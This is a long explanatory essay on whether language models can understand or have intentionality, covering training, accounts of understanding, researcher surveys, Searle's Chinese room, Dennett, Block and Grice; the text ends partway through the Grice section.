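# Intentionality and understanding in language models: must understanding resemble a human speaker's, or can a machine have its own kind?

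## The question, the terms and the systems

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models' fluency has revived an old philosophical dispute about whether a machine can understand anything. People who speak a language mean things by their words, perceive the same world as their listeners and are responsible for what they say. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that understanding requires some or all of these things. Others think a trained model could understand without them, perhaps in a way that no human does.

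A small exchange is enough to raise the issue. A user asks a model for the capital of Spain, and the model answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The answer is true, grammatical and useful. To ask whether there is any understanding here is to ask at least four things:

- Does the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" have a meaning?
- Does the model mean anything by it?
- Does the model understand the sentence?
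- Does the model understand the subject, that is, Spain, its cities and what it is for one of them to be the capital?

These can occur separately in ordinary life. A printed flashcard can carry the sentence with its full meaning, though the card means nothing by it. A tourist who reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a phrasebook to find the station means something by it but may not understand a word. A child can understand the sentence about Madrid and know nothing else about Spain.

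Most tests of models concern understanding of a subject, and a single right answer is little evidence of that. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats understanding a subject as the ability to answer the questions within its scope. On this view, a model that names Madrid as Spain's capital should also be able to answer questions about where the Spanish parliament sits, or whether Barcelona was ever the capital. Nobody can ask every question in the scope, because any scope of interest is enormous and often infinite. Explanations help somewhat, because a model that explains its answer has in effect answered many similar questions.

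Models can give inconsistent answers, so whether they know a fact can depend on how knowledge is defined. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the request is reworded. They also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. If knowledge requires a true belief that fits with everything else the knower believes, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this if a true belief with a sound justification is enough, since it could explain step by step why the platypus counts as a mammal. It also knows this on a more pragmatic definition, which requires only that the belief lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters.

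### Aboutness, intention and two kinds of meaning

Philosophers use the word intentionality for the property of being about something. The idea is medieval, and the German philosopher Franz Brentano revived it in 1874 as the feature that sets mental phenomena apart from physical ones. A belief or a hope, for example, is always about something. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* gives some everyday examples. A thought about one's dog has intentionality. Many philosophers would grant a kind of intentionality to a written sentence or a documentary about the dog, and some would grant it to an unconscious state, such as keeping track of a background sound without being aware of it.

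The sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is about Madrid partly because the name "Madrid" refers to the city. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it stands for. It is much harder to say whether anything inside a language model is also about Madrid. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is the best-known argument that symbol processing alone could never give a model's internal states this kind of meaning. In it, a person answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook but understands none of them.

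Intentionality is easy to confuse with intention. An intention is a commitment to doing something, like the user's intention to find out which city is the capital. Every intention has intentionality, because it is about the thing to do, but not everything with intentionality is an intention. A belief that Madrid lies inland is about Madrid and involves no plan.

We also need to distinguish sentence meaning, which is what the words mean in the language, from speaker meaning, which is what a person means by uttering them. Suppose that someone in Seville needs a paper that only an embassy issues, and asks a friend where in town to get it. The friend replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The sentence means the same as it would in a geography lesson, but the friend means that embassies are in the capital, so the person will have to take a train there. The British philosopher Paul Grice, whose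 analysis of speaker meaning still frames the debate, explained it through communicative intention, which is the speaker's intention to affect a hearer's mind partly by having the hearer recognise that very intention. Anyone who reads English can find the sentence meaning in the model's answer. The answer has speaker meaning only if the model is a speaker, which is an open question.

### How developers build a language model

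The first step is to cut text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, in which a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the text around it. For example, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

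Training in its first and longest stage has one objective. For each position in a text the network must assign a probability to every token that could come next, in view of the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and treat "Madrid" as one token. The penalty is about 4.6 if the network gave "Madrid" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.9. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another, to reduce the penalty. It repeats this across websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. To generate text, the finished network produces probabilities for the next token, software selects a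 likely one and appends it, and the longer text becomes the new input.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Given a question about the capital of Spain, it may answer or it may write more quiz questions, because both are plausible continuations. Developers therefore train it further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, so that it learns the form of a conversation. They also have people rate its outputs, and adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. For reasoning models, they add training on problems, during which the model learns to produce intermediate text before its final answer.

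The training objective alone does not show whether such a model can reason or understand. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does only that and therefore cannot reason or understand. The inference is wrong because later stages of training optimise for things other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point with an analogy from biology. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals defend territories and form social bonds. The argument is sound, but it only removes a bad reason for denying understanding. One still has to examine the trained model to find out whether its simple objective produced sophisticated processing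 or shallow tricks.

The cruder worry is that language models only repeat what they have memorised. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally Blockheads. Models do store some training passages word for word, but they can store only a limited amount this way, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A subtler sceptic accepts this but says that models succeed only on tasks that resemble their training examples. The evidence is that small changes in a task's phrasing or structure can make performance collapse.

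Many systems in use in 2026 extend the text predictor to images, audio and video, which software converts into tokens so that the same network can process them alongside words. Many also have tools, so the model's output can trigger a web search or run a program, and the result is then added to its input. When software repeats this cycle with little or no human prompting, the system becomes an agent, which can work on a task for hours. It might look up the capital of Spain, compare flights to Madrid and book one. This complicates the original question because it is no longer obvious what "model" refers to. The answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain" may come from the trained network alone, or from the network together with a web page it has just retrieved.

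### Which system, which target, which kind of understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, deal with this by requiring the question to take a fixed form: does system S understand target T? Both S and T must be specified before anyone looks for an answer. T might be the grammar of the sentence about Madrid, the meaning of its words, or Spanish political geography, and a system could do well on one of these and poorly on another. They distinguish four levels for S.

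| Level | What counts as the system | The Madrid question at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or architecture, apart from any particular trained model | Can transformer-based language models understand a sentence about Madrid? |
| Trained system | One model with its weights fixed | Does this model, with no outside help, understand the sentence? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with access to resources such as a search engine or human guidance | Does the model understand the sentence when it can consult the web? |
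| Distributed system | Models, tools and people taken as one unit | Do the model, its tools and the user together understand the sentence? |

The same levels apply to people. One can ask whether human beings understand language, whether the graduates of a certain institute understand English or, given pencil and paper, first-order logic, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness. In the last case, the group may have an understanding that no individual member has. The levels can be hard to tell apart in commercial products, some of which pass queries among several underlying models but look like a single model to the user.

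That leaves the word "understand" itself. Chen and colleagues sort the existing proposals into two core accounts. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do: answer questions, predict, solve problems, say what would have happened if things had been different. On a model-based account, it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation whose structure matches the structure of the target. (The "model" here is that internal representation, which a language model may or may not contain.)

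Either account can include two further requirements. The first is a history requirement, that the ability or internal representation must have come about through a suitable connection with the target. For example, an AI therapist might have learned about a patient named Alex from many conversations. A different Alex, similar in all relevant respects, would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met him or her. If it seems right that the system understands only the Alex it has talked to, then history matters. The second requirement is experience. It seems plausible that nobody fully understands another person's grief without some sense of what grief feels like. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience, where it matters, is a necessary cause of understanding rather than a part of it. Perhaps a person must have loved to form an adequate idea of love, but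 the understanding consists in having the idea.

### Why a test score does not settle the matter

Two imaginary programs show how much depends on the choice of account. Both predict how far an object falls in a certain number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed distances for a finite set of times, and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics:

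d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a fall of 19.6 metres in two seconds. It ignores air friction, so a real object falls a little less far, and a table of real observations can be more accurate. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION answers 76%.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists partly or wholly in performing well on the test, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode thinks the score is indirect evidence of understanding at best, and that EQUATION understands more because its internal structure captures something about how falling works that is at most implicit in a table. Running the test again would not settle their disagreement, because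 they disagree about whether the score constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it.

A model-based account supports Dr Decode because EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. But internal structure may not be enough for understanding. If a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but they keep misapplying it, it is doubtful that they understand gravity.

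An ability-based account need not support Dr Benchmark's view, because it can consider performance on new cases. If both programs are asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. The ability-based account then also favours EQUATION, but it becomes unclear how far the ability extends. EQUATION will do badly with a feather, or with a stone sinking in water, so perhaps it understands only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Whoever designs the test must also decide which new cases are fair, and that decision already involves a view of the structure the system ought to have grasped. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this makes the two accounts converge in practice.

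The comparison is less one-sided if understanding requires a certain kind of history. If the entries in LOOK-UP record actual measurements, the table is directly connected to real falling objects, including the effects of air friction. That might justify attributing some narrow understanding to LOOK-UP, though hardly an understanding of gravity. The example leaves the origin of EQUATION unspecified. Requiring experience doesn't readily settle whether either program understands.

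*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a similar case in a real system, BERT, an early language model from Google that was tested on reasoning about arguments. Each item presented an argument and two statements, and the task was to pick the statement consistent with the argument. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life; the statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT scored close to human level. Then a research group found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct choice. When the group altered the items to remove these cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing.

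BERT is long out of date, and its failure on this test is no evidence about the models of 2026, but the lesson about inference still holds. When law graduates pass the bar exam, examiners infer that they understand the law, because people who can pass have generally studied the material and can apply it to cases that weren't on the exam. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could score in the top 10% on the exam without any experience of legal practice, and possibly without the general ability that the exam is meant to detect. Similarly, a person who answers correctly about Madrid would normally have a good deal of other knowledge, but whether a model does has to be checked separately.

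Chen and colleagues do not choose among the accounts, and they allow that different purposes may call for different ones. If people use a system as a tool, its ability may be all that matters. Researchers who study a chess program to learn about chess will care what is inside it. For a therapist or a companion, history and experience plausibly matter more. This pluralism resolves disputes in which people use one word for different things. Other disputes remain, because someone who says that a model can never understand a sentence usually means that one of these requirements is necessary whatever the purpose.

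### Human-analogous and machine-specific understanding

Two working labels, neither standard in the literature, help to keep such claims apart. Human-analogous understanding meets the same conditions as a human speaker's understanding. Those conditions are disputed, but the main candidates are that the speaker means something by the words, shares a perceived situation with the hearer, and bears responsibility for what is said. Machine-specific understanding is understanding that someone attributes to a model on grounds that do not require the model to resemble a human speaker, such as a range of abilities, a type of internal organisation, or both.

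Mitchell and Krakauer supply much of the motivation for the second label. They describe human understanding as relying on concepts, which are compressed mental models of causes and effects. People build these models from little data and can use them to explain, generalise and imagine alternatives. Language models instead pick up statistical correlations on a scale that no person could handle. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would make sense to speak of "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" if such correlations one day supported abilities equal to human ones, or abilities that people lack. They also raise the possibility that talk of understanding in such systems is simply a category error.

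Later work has moved towards describing how models differ from humans. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on studies of models' internal computations. It finds forms of organisation that could support something like understanding, but also finds that models, unlike humans, exploit many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. It proposes comparing AI understanding with human understanding instead of treating understanding as a yes-or-no question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but lack a body, continuous learning and the kind of stable internal state that would support human-like, experiential understanding.

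If any useful output counts as machine-specific understanding, then LOOK-UP has that kind of understanding of falling objects, and the term is useless. Anyone who proposes such a kind therefore needs a standard that some capable systems would fail, and it must be a standard for understanding, not just for being good at something. In the Madrid case, it might require the model to answer consistently however the user words the question, draw the right consequences, and do both by using an internal state that tracks the city. It would not require the model to intend to inform anyone or to have seen Madrid.

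### What researchers have believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and the results cover 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure was 67% for models that also learn from images and other kinds of data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure how much a model understands.

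The even split is now dated, and the question was about what some model could achieve in principle, not about existing machines. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so two researchers with identical expectations of the technology could have answered differently. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% of those in Europe.

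Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. About 29% agreed that the systems available at the time were intelligent, but only 36% marked language understanding when asked which listed abilities those systems lacked. Højer and colleagues see a change since 2022. The comparison is weak because the later question was about existing systems, and because respondents who left an ability unmarked did not necessarily think the systems had it. For example, 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body.

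Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, roughly half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, a related question: whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 11% said that models know things now and 54% said that they do not. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, 34% to 31%. Both groups were more inclined to say that models could know things in theory. Fierro and colleagues also asked whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. Among the computer scientists, 44% wanted different definitions and 34% wanted a single one, while the philosophers split 33% to 30%.

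## Original and derived intentionality

A road map of Spain is about Spain, and the dot labelled "Madrid" is about Madrid. The dot has this aboutness only because cartographers drew it to stand for the city and drivers read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A driver's belief that Madrid lies ahead seems different, because it is about Madrid whether or not anyone interprets it. People who accept the distinction say that the belief has original intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing has in its own right. (Some of them say "intrinsic" instead.)

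A thermostat is a harder case. A metal strip inside it bends as the air warms, and would do so even if nobody knew what it was for. If someone hangs the thermostat above a radiator, it may turn the heating off while the rest of the room is freezing. The strip has responded correctly to the air around it. The thermostat still seems to have got the temperature wrong, but this counts as an error only because people installed it to regulate the room.

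The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied that any theory with this consequence is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. He thought people attribute beliefs to tools because tools are extensions of their purposes.

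When a language model prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has at least derived intentionality, since English speakers can read it. The dispute is whether anything in the model has original intentionality.

### The Chinese room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer "no" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail.

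Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean.

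The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the narrow version of the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also drew a wider conclusion, about programs and minds in general:

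4. A program consists entirely of formal operations, which pick out symbols by their shape.
5. Mental states such as beliefs have content, meaning that they are about something.
6. Formal operations are not enough by themselves to give symbols content.
7. Therefore running a program is never enough by itself to produce mental states.

Critics mostly attack the claim that formal operations cannot give symbols content. Searle supports it with the Chinese room, where he performs all the operations and the symbols remain meaningless to him. A simpler example is a sorting program, which goes through the same steps whether its numbers are house prices or temperatures, so the steps alone do not make the numbers about either.

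### Three replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols.

Searle answers that he could memorise the whole system and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some critics say that a subsystem inside him would understand it. Searle replies that their only reason for saying this is that the subsystem turns the right inputs into the right outputs. His stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

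The memorising answer is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do things that the whole person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which modules in the brain solve equations that enable people to catch cricket balls, though few catchers could solve them. It also describes an argument by David Cole, who imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's or reflect his memories. Any understanding the program created would belong to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that none exists. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Searle made the system sound trivial by describing it as a person and "bits of paper", and suggested instead imagining a person together with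 the Library of Congress and its staff.

Given these objections, a defender of strong AI need not accept the first premise as it stands. They can say that running the program creates something that understands Chinese, without saying that whoever runs it does. This blocks the narrow argument but gives no reason to think that anything in the room understands, which was Searle's other complaint about the reply.

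The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are causally connected to things such as hamburgers.

Searle points out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Searle's answer has the same weakness as the one about memorising, because the robot may know things that Searle, inside it, does not. The room does not settle the separate question of whether symbols need grounding, meaning a connection to things other than symbols.

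In the **brain-simulator reply**, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. If the machine does not understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

Searle replaces the computer with a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man turns the taps that the program specifies and the Chinese answers come out at the far end, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle says that what matters is the power of neuron firings to produce mental states, and that the simulation copies only their formal pattern, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

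The rainstorm comparison assumes the point at issue. A simulated calculation is a calculation. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the causal role it plays, and they think understanding is more like calculating than like rain.

### What Searle held about brains

Searle allowed that things other than biological brains might understand. He took it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and inferred that any other mechanism would need causal powers equal to the brain's to produce it. He thought Martians made of different stuff might have such powers, and called this "an empirical question", like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. He also thought an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the relevant powers. He even allowed that digital computers can think, in the sense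 that brains think and can be described as running programs.

Searle denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and he thought it obvious that these have no intentionality. On his view, a language model could therefore understand only if its hardware had powers beyond those needed to run the program. He never said which properties of neurons supply these powers, so his position provides no test for whether a computer chip has them.

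### Dennett and the vending machine

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, denies that anything, including people, has original intentionality. One of his examples is a drinks machine in the United States that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, and occasionally a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state. The state the disc causes is a mistake only because the machine's owners want it to detect quarters.

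Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters. Nothing inside the machine changes. But if a local drinks company chose it for its ability to accept quarter-balboas, its state now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter. Believers in original intentionality accept this about the machine, but they insist that a person is different and that there is always a fact about what someone's thought really means, even if nobody can discover it.

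Dennett replies with a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates inside a robot whose task is to protect its owner until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and negotiate with rival robots, so it has to make its own plans, some of which may go against its owner's interests. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot's plans are about things only because of its owner's purposes. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, holds that people are survival machines that natural selection designed for the benefit of their genes, which would make human intentionality derived as well.

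Dennett says that people derive meaning from their genes, which is odd because, as he admits, genes cannot mean anything. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without representing that reason. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. When two interpretations of an organism's function fit equally well, he thinks no deeper fact determines which is correct, and he says the same of human thoughts.

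The robot story is good evidence that having a designer does not prevent a system from having whatever intentionality people have, but weaker evidence that people have no original intentionality. The robot's owner had purposes to pass on and natural selection has none, so someone could accept the whole evolutionary account and still conclude that original intentionality began with organisms.

The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between the two, in correspondence that Dennett quotes. He thought that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it is created but could acquire it by learning, because its internal states would then get their functions from its own history and not from an engineer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when it can be mistaken.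 Many language models have something like this line, because developers stop adjusting the weights before release. But the developers could have stopped a week earlier, and it would be strange if the stopping date decided what the model's states mean.

### The intentional stance and interpretationism

Dennett's positive view rests on what he calls the intentional stance. Someone who adopts this stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing a chess computer does this when they expect it to protect its queen; they would have no hope of predicting the move from the voltages in its circuits.

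Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Interpretationists think there is nothing more to having a belief than this, so they don't regard such talk as a convenient fiction. They need not attribute beliefs to thermostats, since a short description of the metal strip explains everything a thermostat does.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, notes that critics have attacked the idea that intentionality depends on a stance people are free to adopt or not. In Searle's version of this objection, if the difference between minds and other things depended only on the observer, people could treat hurricanes as having minds and one another as having none. The interpretationist can answer that people may choose which interpretation to try but not whether it works.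 Treating a hurricane as an agent that wants to reach Florida predicts its path worse than meteorology does. This answer explains why hurricanes don't count as having minds, but it doesn't settle cases in which two interpretations work equally well. Searle would say that one of them may still be true, while Dennett would deny that any further fact decides between them.

### Block's look-up table

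Blockhead, a machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant database, is a problem for any interpretationist who looks only at behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one of them makes sense. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin the same way, picks one at random and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour conversational test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

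Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters and its internal processes do not. An interpretationist could instead respond that the list and the programmers' choices explain the machine's replies better than beliefs of its own would.

Block's conclusion rules out one kind of processing, but it does not require intelligent systems to process information as people do. He says it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved like humans but had very different psychological mechanisms. He also expects that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it.

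A trained model is too small to be such a table. Choi (2026) calculates in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that a 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words. Storing a 100-word reply to each would take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those word strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it has to compute most of its replies from something far more compact than a list. This does not show that the model understands, since a pocket calculator also computes its answers.

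### Does the room still apply to trained networks?

Choi argues that the rulebook in Searle's room could not be the sort of phrasebook many people imagine, which would be close to Block's machine. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, so a finite book has to contain a method for multiplying. Choi also argues that formal operations are sufficient for meaning wherever correct answers can be specified, because meaning in such a domain is just the arrangement of operations that produces correct outputs. This replaces Searle's question with a different one. Searle agreed that a computer types the right answer to two plus two, but denied that it has any idea that "4" means four.

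In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues more carefully that the Chinese room is out of date. Kim calls it an implementation-dependent thought experiment, meaning that it persuades people because of a particular picture of how the machine works. In this picture, a designer writes the rules in advance, the symbols are systematically related only as the rules state, and nothing in the system registers what kind of topic it is processing. Trained networks fit this picture badly because they learn their own internal representations, in which related words and things have related positions. There is also some evidence that models can report on their internal states. When a researcher at Anthropic inserted a concept into models' activations, the best model identified it about 20% of the time.

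Kim's other complaint is that the debate treats understanding as something a system either has or lacks. Kim proposes three dimensions:

- structural: how far the system's internal states preserve relations among things in the world
- self-modelling: how far its reports about itself depend causally on its internal states
- phenomenal: whether it has subjective experience

Kim rates current language models high on the structural dimension and low but above zero on self-modelling, and leaves their rating on the phenomenal dimension open. The Chinese room scores near zero on the structural and self-modelling dimensions.

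Kim does not claim to refute Searle, and Searle's original argument can accommodate much of this. Searle said that the person in the room could have any formal program. Someone could in principle run a language model by hand, converting each Chinese character into a list of numbers and then multiplying and adding for many lifetimes, without learning any Chinese. It makes no difference that training produced the numbers, and Searle had already considered a program that copies a network shaped by learning in his brain-simulator case.

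Searle accepted that understanding has degrees and kinds. He answered "of course, of course" to that suggestion, and said that he understood stories less well in French than in English, and less well still in German. But he claimed that the computer has no understanding at all. Kim's proposal therefore conflicts with Searle's claim only if structure or self-modelling counts as some understanding by itself, which Searle would deny. The room's low structural score is also doubtful, since a rulebook good enough for open-ended conversation would need a great deal of structure.

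Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes further and treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle. Networks recognise faces and produce fluent text, which shows that these abilities do not require a biological brain. But Searle assumed perfect performance from the start, so better performance cannot refute him. Trained networks do make it seem less obvious that nothing in the room understands. The idea that a man and some slips of paper understand Chinese is easier to dismiss than the idea that a trained network does, because the network has an elaborate internal organisation that nobody wrote and that researchers only partly understand.

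### Would consciousness supply the meaning?

In later work, Searle stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the 1980 argument does not directly support this change, but it does suggest that consciousness might be what the room lacks. Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness would not be enough.

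A person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them is conscious and draws each sign on purpose. An Egyptologist could read the result, but it means nothing to the copyist. Krzanowski distinguishes procedural intentionality, which is the directedness of an action towards a goal, from semantic intentionality, which belongs to states such as beliefs that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. The copyist has only procedural intentionality towards the signs. On this argument, a conscious language model could be in the same position. To mean something by its words, it would also have to be committed to their content, which includes being sensitive to error and to reasons.

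The copyist, like the man in the Chinese room, shows that a conscious being can produce symbols it does not understand. But the copyist has many other meaningful states, such as the belief that the next sign is a bird, so the example does not settle whether a being could be conscious and have no meaningful states at all.

Krzanowski's claim that current models lack any commitment to truth needs separate support. It relies heavily on the fact that the models optimise statistical objectives. Millière and Buckner's point about redescription applies here, because a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Krzanowski allows that a sufficiently complex functional organisation might produce such a commitment, but sees no mechanism for it in current models.

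### If the distinction is kept, and if it is dropped

If no intentionality is original, it makes no sense to ask whether a model's states are really about Madrid once everyone agrees on the model's behavior, inner workings and history, and on which interpretation explains it best. The other main questions about models remain either way, but what would count as an answer depends on whether any intentionality is original.

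| Question | If some intentionality is original | If none is |
|---|---|---|
| Do a model's words have meaning and reference? | They may borrow both from people, even if the model means nothing by them. | They may still get both from people, but people's own thoughts are not an underived source. |
| Does a model intend to communicate? | Its behaviour is evidence but cannot settle the matter. | It does if attributing the intention best explains what it does. |
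| Does understanding require shared perception or responsibility? | Either might be what gives a system aboutness of its own. | Either matters only if it changes which interpretation is best. |
| What do a model's internal representations show? | Something must still make them about the world. | They can help to decide between interpretations. |
| Could a model have a different kind of understanding? | Only if it has some original intentionality. | Yes, if its abilities and organisation justify the word. |
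| Could it have concepts that no human has? | Only if its states are about things without a person's help, since nobody has the concept to lend. | Yes, if attributing them explains its behaviour better than human concepts do. |

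## Whether words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning

A friend who says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" chooses those words to tell someone something. When a language model prints the same sentence, no engineer has composed it, and the model may not intend to inform anyone. The sentence still seems to be about Madrid. But according to one tradition in the philosophy of language, the meaning of all words comes from what speakers intend, and some philosophers have concluded from this that models' outputs mean nothing.

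### Grice's analysis

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, starts from two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. Grice wanted to analyse the second kind of meaning, which is found in language, gestures and signals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She means that the other driver's lights are off if she has three intentions:

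1. The other driver should come to believe that his lights are off.
2. He should recognise that she intends him to believe this.
3. His recognising it should be part of his reason for believing it.

Grice added the second and third clauses to deal with counterexamples. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect its owner. This person intends to produce a belief, but the handkerchief doesn't mean that its owner is the murderer. The second clause excludes this case because the detective is not supposed to recognise the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he does want her to recognise that he intends her to believe John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions, so the third clause excludes this case.

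The third clause also separates photographs from drawings. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man will grow suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the person who drew it wanted to inform him and was not just doodling.

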